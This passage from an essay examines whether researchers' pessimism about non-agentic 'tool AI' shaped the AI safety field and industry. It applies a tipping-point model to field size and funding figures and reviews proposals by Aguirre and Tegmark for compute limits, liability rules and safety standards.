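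In this model, beliefs decide the outcome only when the field has between 40 and 200 members. The whole AI safety field used to be smaller than that. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical safety and 500 on other safety work, such as policy. It estimated about 50 technical researchers for 2015, but a commenter who had been around then guessed there were at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high.

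With 30 people, the field could not have reached a tipping point of 40 even if all of them had been optimists, so pessimism would have made no difference. By 2022 there were about 300 technical researchers. Optimists could then have started a field fairly easily, since they needed only 40 people, or 13% of the total, while pessimists needed 200, or two thirds, which would have been almost hopeless. If the essays ever had this effect, it was more likely around 2020 than when Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were first arguing. These dates depend on the invented numbers, and doubling a would double both tipping points.

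The model also leaves out a reason to join a field when n is small. The first person to study a problem can often find the easy results, and effective altruists deliberately look for problems that others neglect. The model predicts that a lone researcher gains nothing, yet Armstrong, Drexler and others published proposals with few colleagues to help them. Pessimism may therefore have kept the field small without being able to stop all research in it.

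A funder could also have hired enough people at once to pass the tipping point. Assuming each researcher costs $250,000 a year, 40 would cost $10 million a year and 200 would cost $50 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. A funder who thought 40 researchers were enough could have started the field with a quarter of that, while one who thought it needed 200 would have considered the whole budget too small.

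### The same model in a company

Safety funders now have far more money. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of 11 funders compiled in 2026, gives figures totaling about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. The totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others, and they also include policy work and training. Still, 200 researchers at the assumed salary would now cost less than 3% of a year's funding, so lack of money is a much weaker excuse for neglect than it was in 2019.

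Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, over seven times what all the listed safety funders gave that year. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was $27 million.

The gap seems to have remained large in 2026. According to Sacra, which analyzes technology companies, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it isn't a research budget. At that rate, the $1.8 billion that safety funders expect to give in the whole year would last 17 days. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A company in that position can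 hardly afford a product that would earn less.

The tipping model gives a very different result with a company's numbers. Suppose, again for illustration, that agents earn a company $10 billion a year, and that each researcher on non-agentic designs would add $5 million a year if customers used the results. Even if the company were certain that customers would use them, it would need 2,000 researchers to match the revenue from agents. That is more than three times the estimated technical staff of the safety field. At p = 0.5 it would need 4,000. Changing the company's beliefs would not be enough, because agents would still earn it much more money.

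A company also has better sources for p than a forum post, because it can see what its customers renew and what its rivals sell. Safety researchers in 2018 had neither source, so they had more reason to rely on each other's forecasts.

Small groups can still have large effects on an industry when they act early. In 2015 Altman believed that nobody could stop the development of AI, and OpenAI then gave other companies a reason to hurry. His belief is therefore a better example of a possible self-fulfilling prophecy than anything in the dispute over tool AI. Merton describes two nations that believe war is inevitable, answer each other's "defensive" moves with more weapons, and so help to cause the war. But Altman's forecast would have supported building a tool as much as building an agent.

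### What could link the researchers to the companies

A small community could influence the field most directly by producing a cheap, working design for a non-agentic tool. If a safety group had already paid for the research, a company would only have to compare the costs and sales of the tool with those of an agent. It might choose the tool for a hospital, where mistakes are expensive and a minute's wait for a doctor's approval is acceptable.

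Regulation could make agents less profitable. A company that had to pay for all the damage its agents caused, instead of leaving other people to bear most of it, might earn more from a tool.

A whole laboratory could also switch to non-agentic design at once, bringing hundreds of engineers and enough computing power to train a large model. Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in, and switching together would avoid this difficulty. A modest payment will not persuade one driver to use the other side of the road alone, but Sweden changed sides in 1967 by requiring all its drivers to switch on the same morning.

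Pessimism among safety researchers could have made each of these steps less likely, since people who expect tools to fail won't build prototypes or lobby for laws that favor them. The essays might therefore have affected industry indirectly, but only through several uncertain steps. If more research had a 30% chance of producing a working design, that design had a 30% chance of being cheap enough, and a large company then had a 30% chance of adopting it, the chance of all three would be under 3%.

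### If the pessimists were right

The simplest objection is that the pessimism was accurate. Suppose the chance that anyone will use non-agentic designs is 0.1, however many people study them. Researchers who hear this forecast and choose another topic are like depositors who leave a bank that really is insolvent. The forecast reduces the amount of research, but that reduction isn't what makes it true. So the essays could have had a large effect on the safety community (E, as defined at the start) even though their forecast was never false.

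Merton used a historical case to tell the two situations apart. White American unionists excluded Black workers from their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. The exclusion left those workers few other ways into industrial jobs, so many took work from employers facing strikes. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. The exclusion had produced the strikebreaking that the unionists used to justify it.

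One test would be to give non-agentic design enough people and money, then see whether anybody uses the results. LawZero has hardly begun that test. There is more evidence about the forecast that companies would prefer agents. Chinese companies built agents although they had little to do with the essays against tool AI, and armies gave their drones more autonomy for reasons of their own. It therefore looks as though the forecast was correct and would have come true even if nobody had published it.

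The chance that someone will use the research, p, can be much higher than the chance that tools will beat agents in the market. Suppose tools have a 5% chance of winning, and there is a further 35% chance that they lose but companies use non-agentic predictors to check their agents. Then p is 0.4 and the tipping point is 50 people. A researcher who counts only the 5% will put the tipping point at 400, and so can be right about the market but much too pessimistic about the research. The field will then stay empty, which will seem to confirm the pessimism. This is a more plausible self-fulfilling error than a mistaken belief that agents would sell.

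### The view that the path is a choice

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, rejects the idea that agents have to win. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls the current race an "implicit choice" that governments could reverse, as they have with space weapons and human eugenics. He wants governments to prevent companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and to encourage powerful tools instead.

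Under his plan, governments would measure how much computing power companies use and set hard limits on it for both training and operation. Because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips, he thinks inspectors could enforce the limits through those companies, partly with security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have a safe harbor from that liability.

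This fits Merton's view that changing an institution does more than changing people's minds. A country that can verify that its rival is observing limits has less reason to race, just as an insured depositor has less reason to join a bank run. Such a law is also compatible with Gwern's forecast of lasting pressure toward agents.

*The Hopium Wars*, an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark, proposes a similar strategy without waiting for a treaty. It compares AI with drugs and aircraft, which companies may sell only after meeting national safety standards. Countries adopted those standards out of self-interest and coordinated them later. An AI that nobody knows how to control would fail such a standard, so its developers would have a strong financial reason to learn how to control it. One commenter doubted that so many parties could reach agreement, given how badly treaty-making has gone for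 nuclear weapons and the climate.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker for military AI. A country loses little by banning a poisonous medicine that its rival allows, but it may believe that it would lose a great deal by giving up military AI. As long as both sides believe this, national self-interest favors racing. Aguirre acknowledges that what is missing is political and social will.

Aguirre writes that general AI has been the field's goal since its beginning, and that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all started with that aim. He attributes the race to build it to the hope of automating much of the world's labor, to rivalry between nations and to the desire for power. He does not blame arguments against tool AI, and on his account, better essays about tools in 2012 would not have stopped the race.

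Tegmark's idea of a tool is also wider than Karnofsky's, since it includes systems that are autonomous but narrow, such as self-driving cars. A law based on this definition could restrain the most dangerous agents and still leave companies free to sell many others. It would reward research on non-agentic designs only where a company wanted an AI that was both very general and very intelligent, because only then would the company have to give up autonomy.
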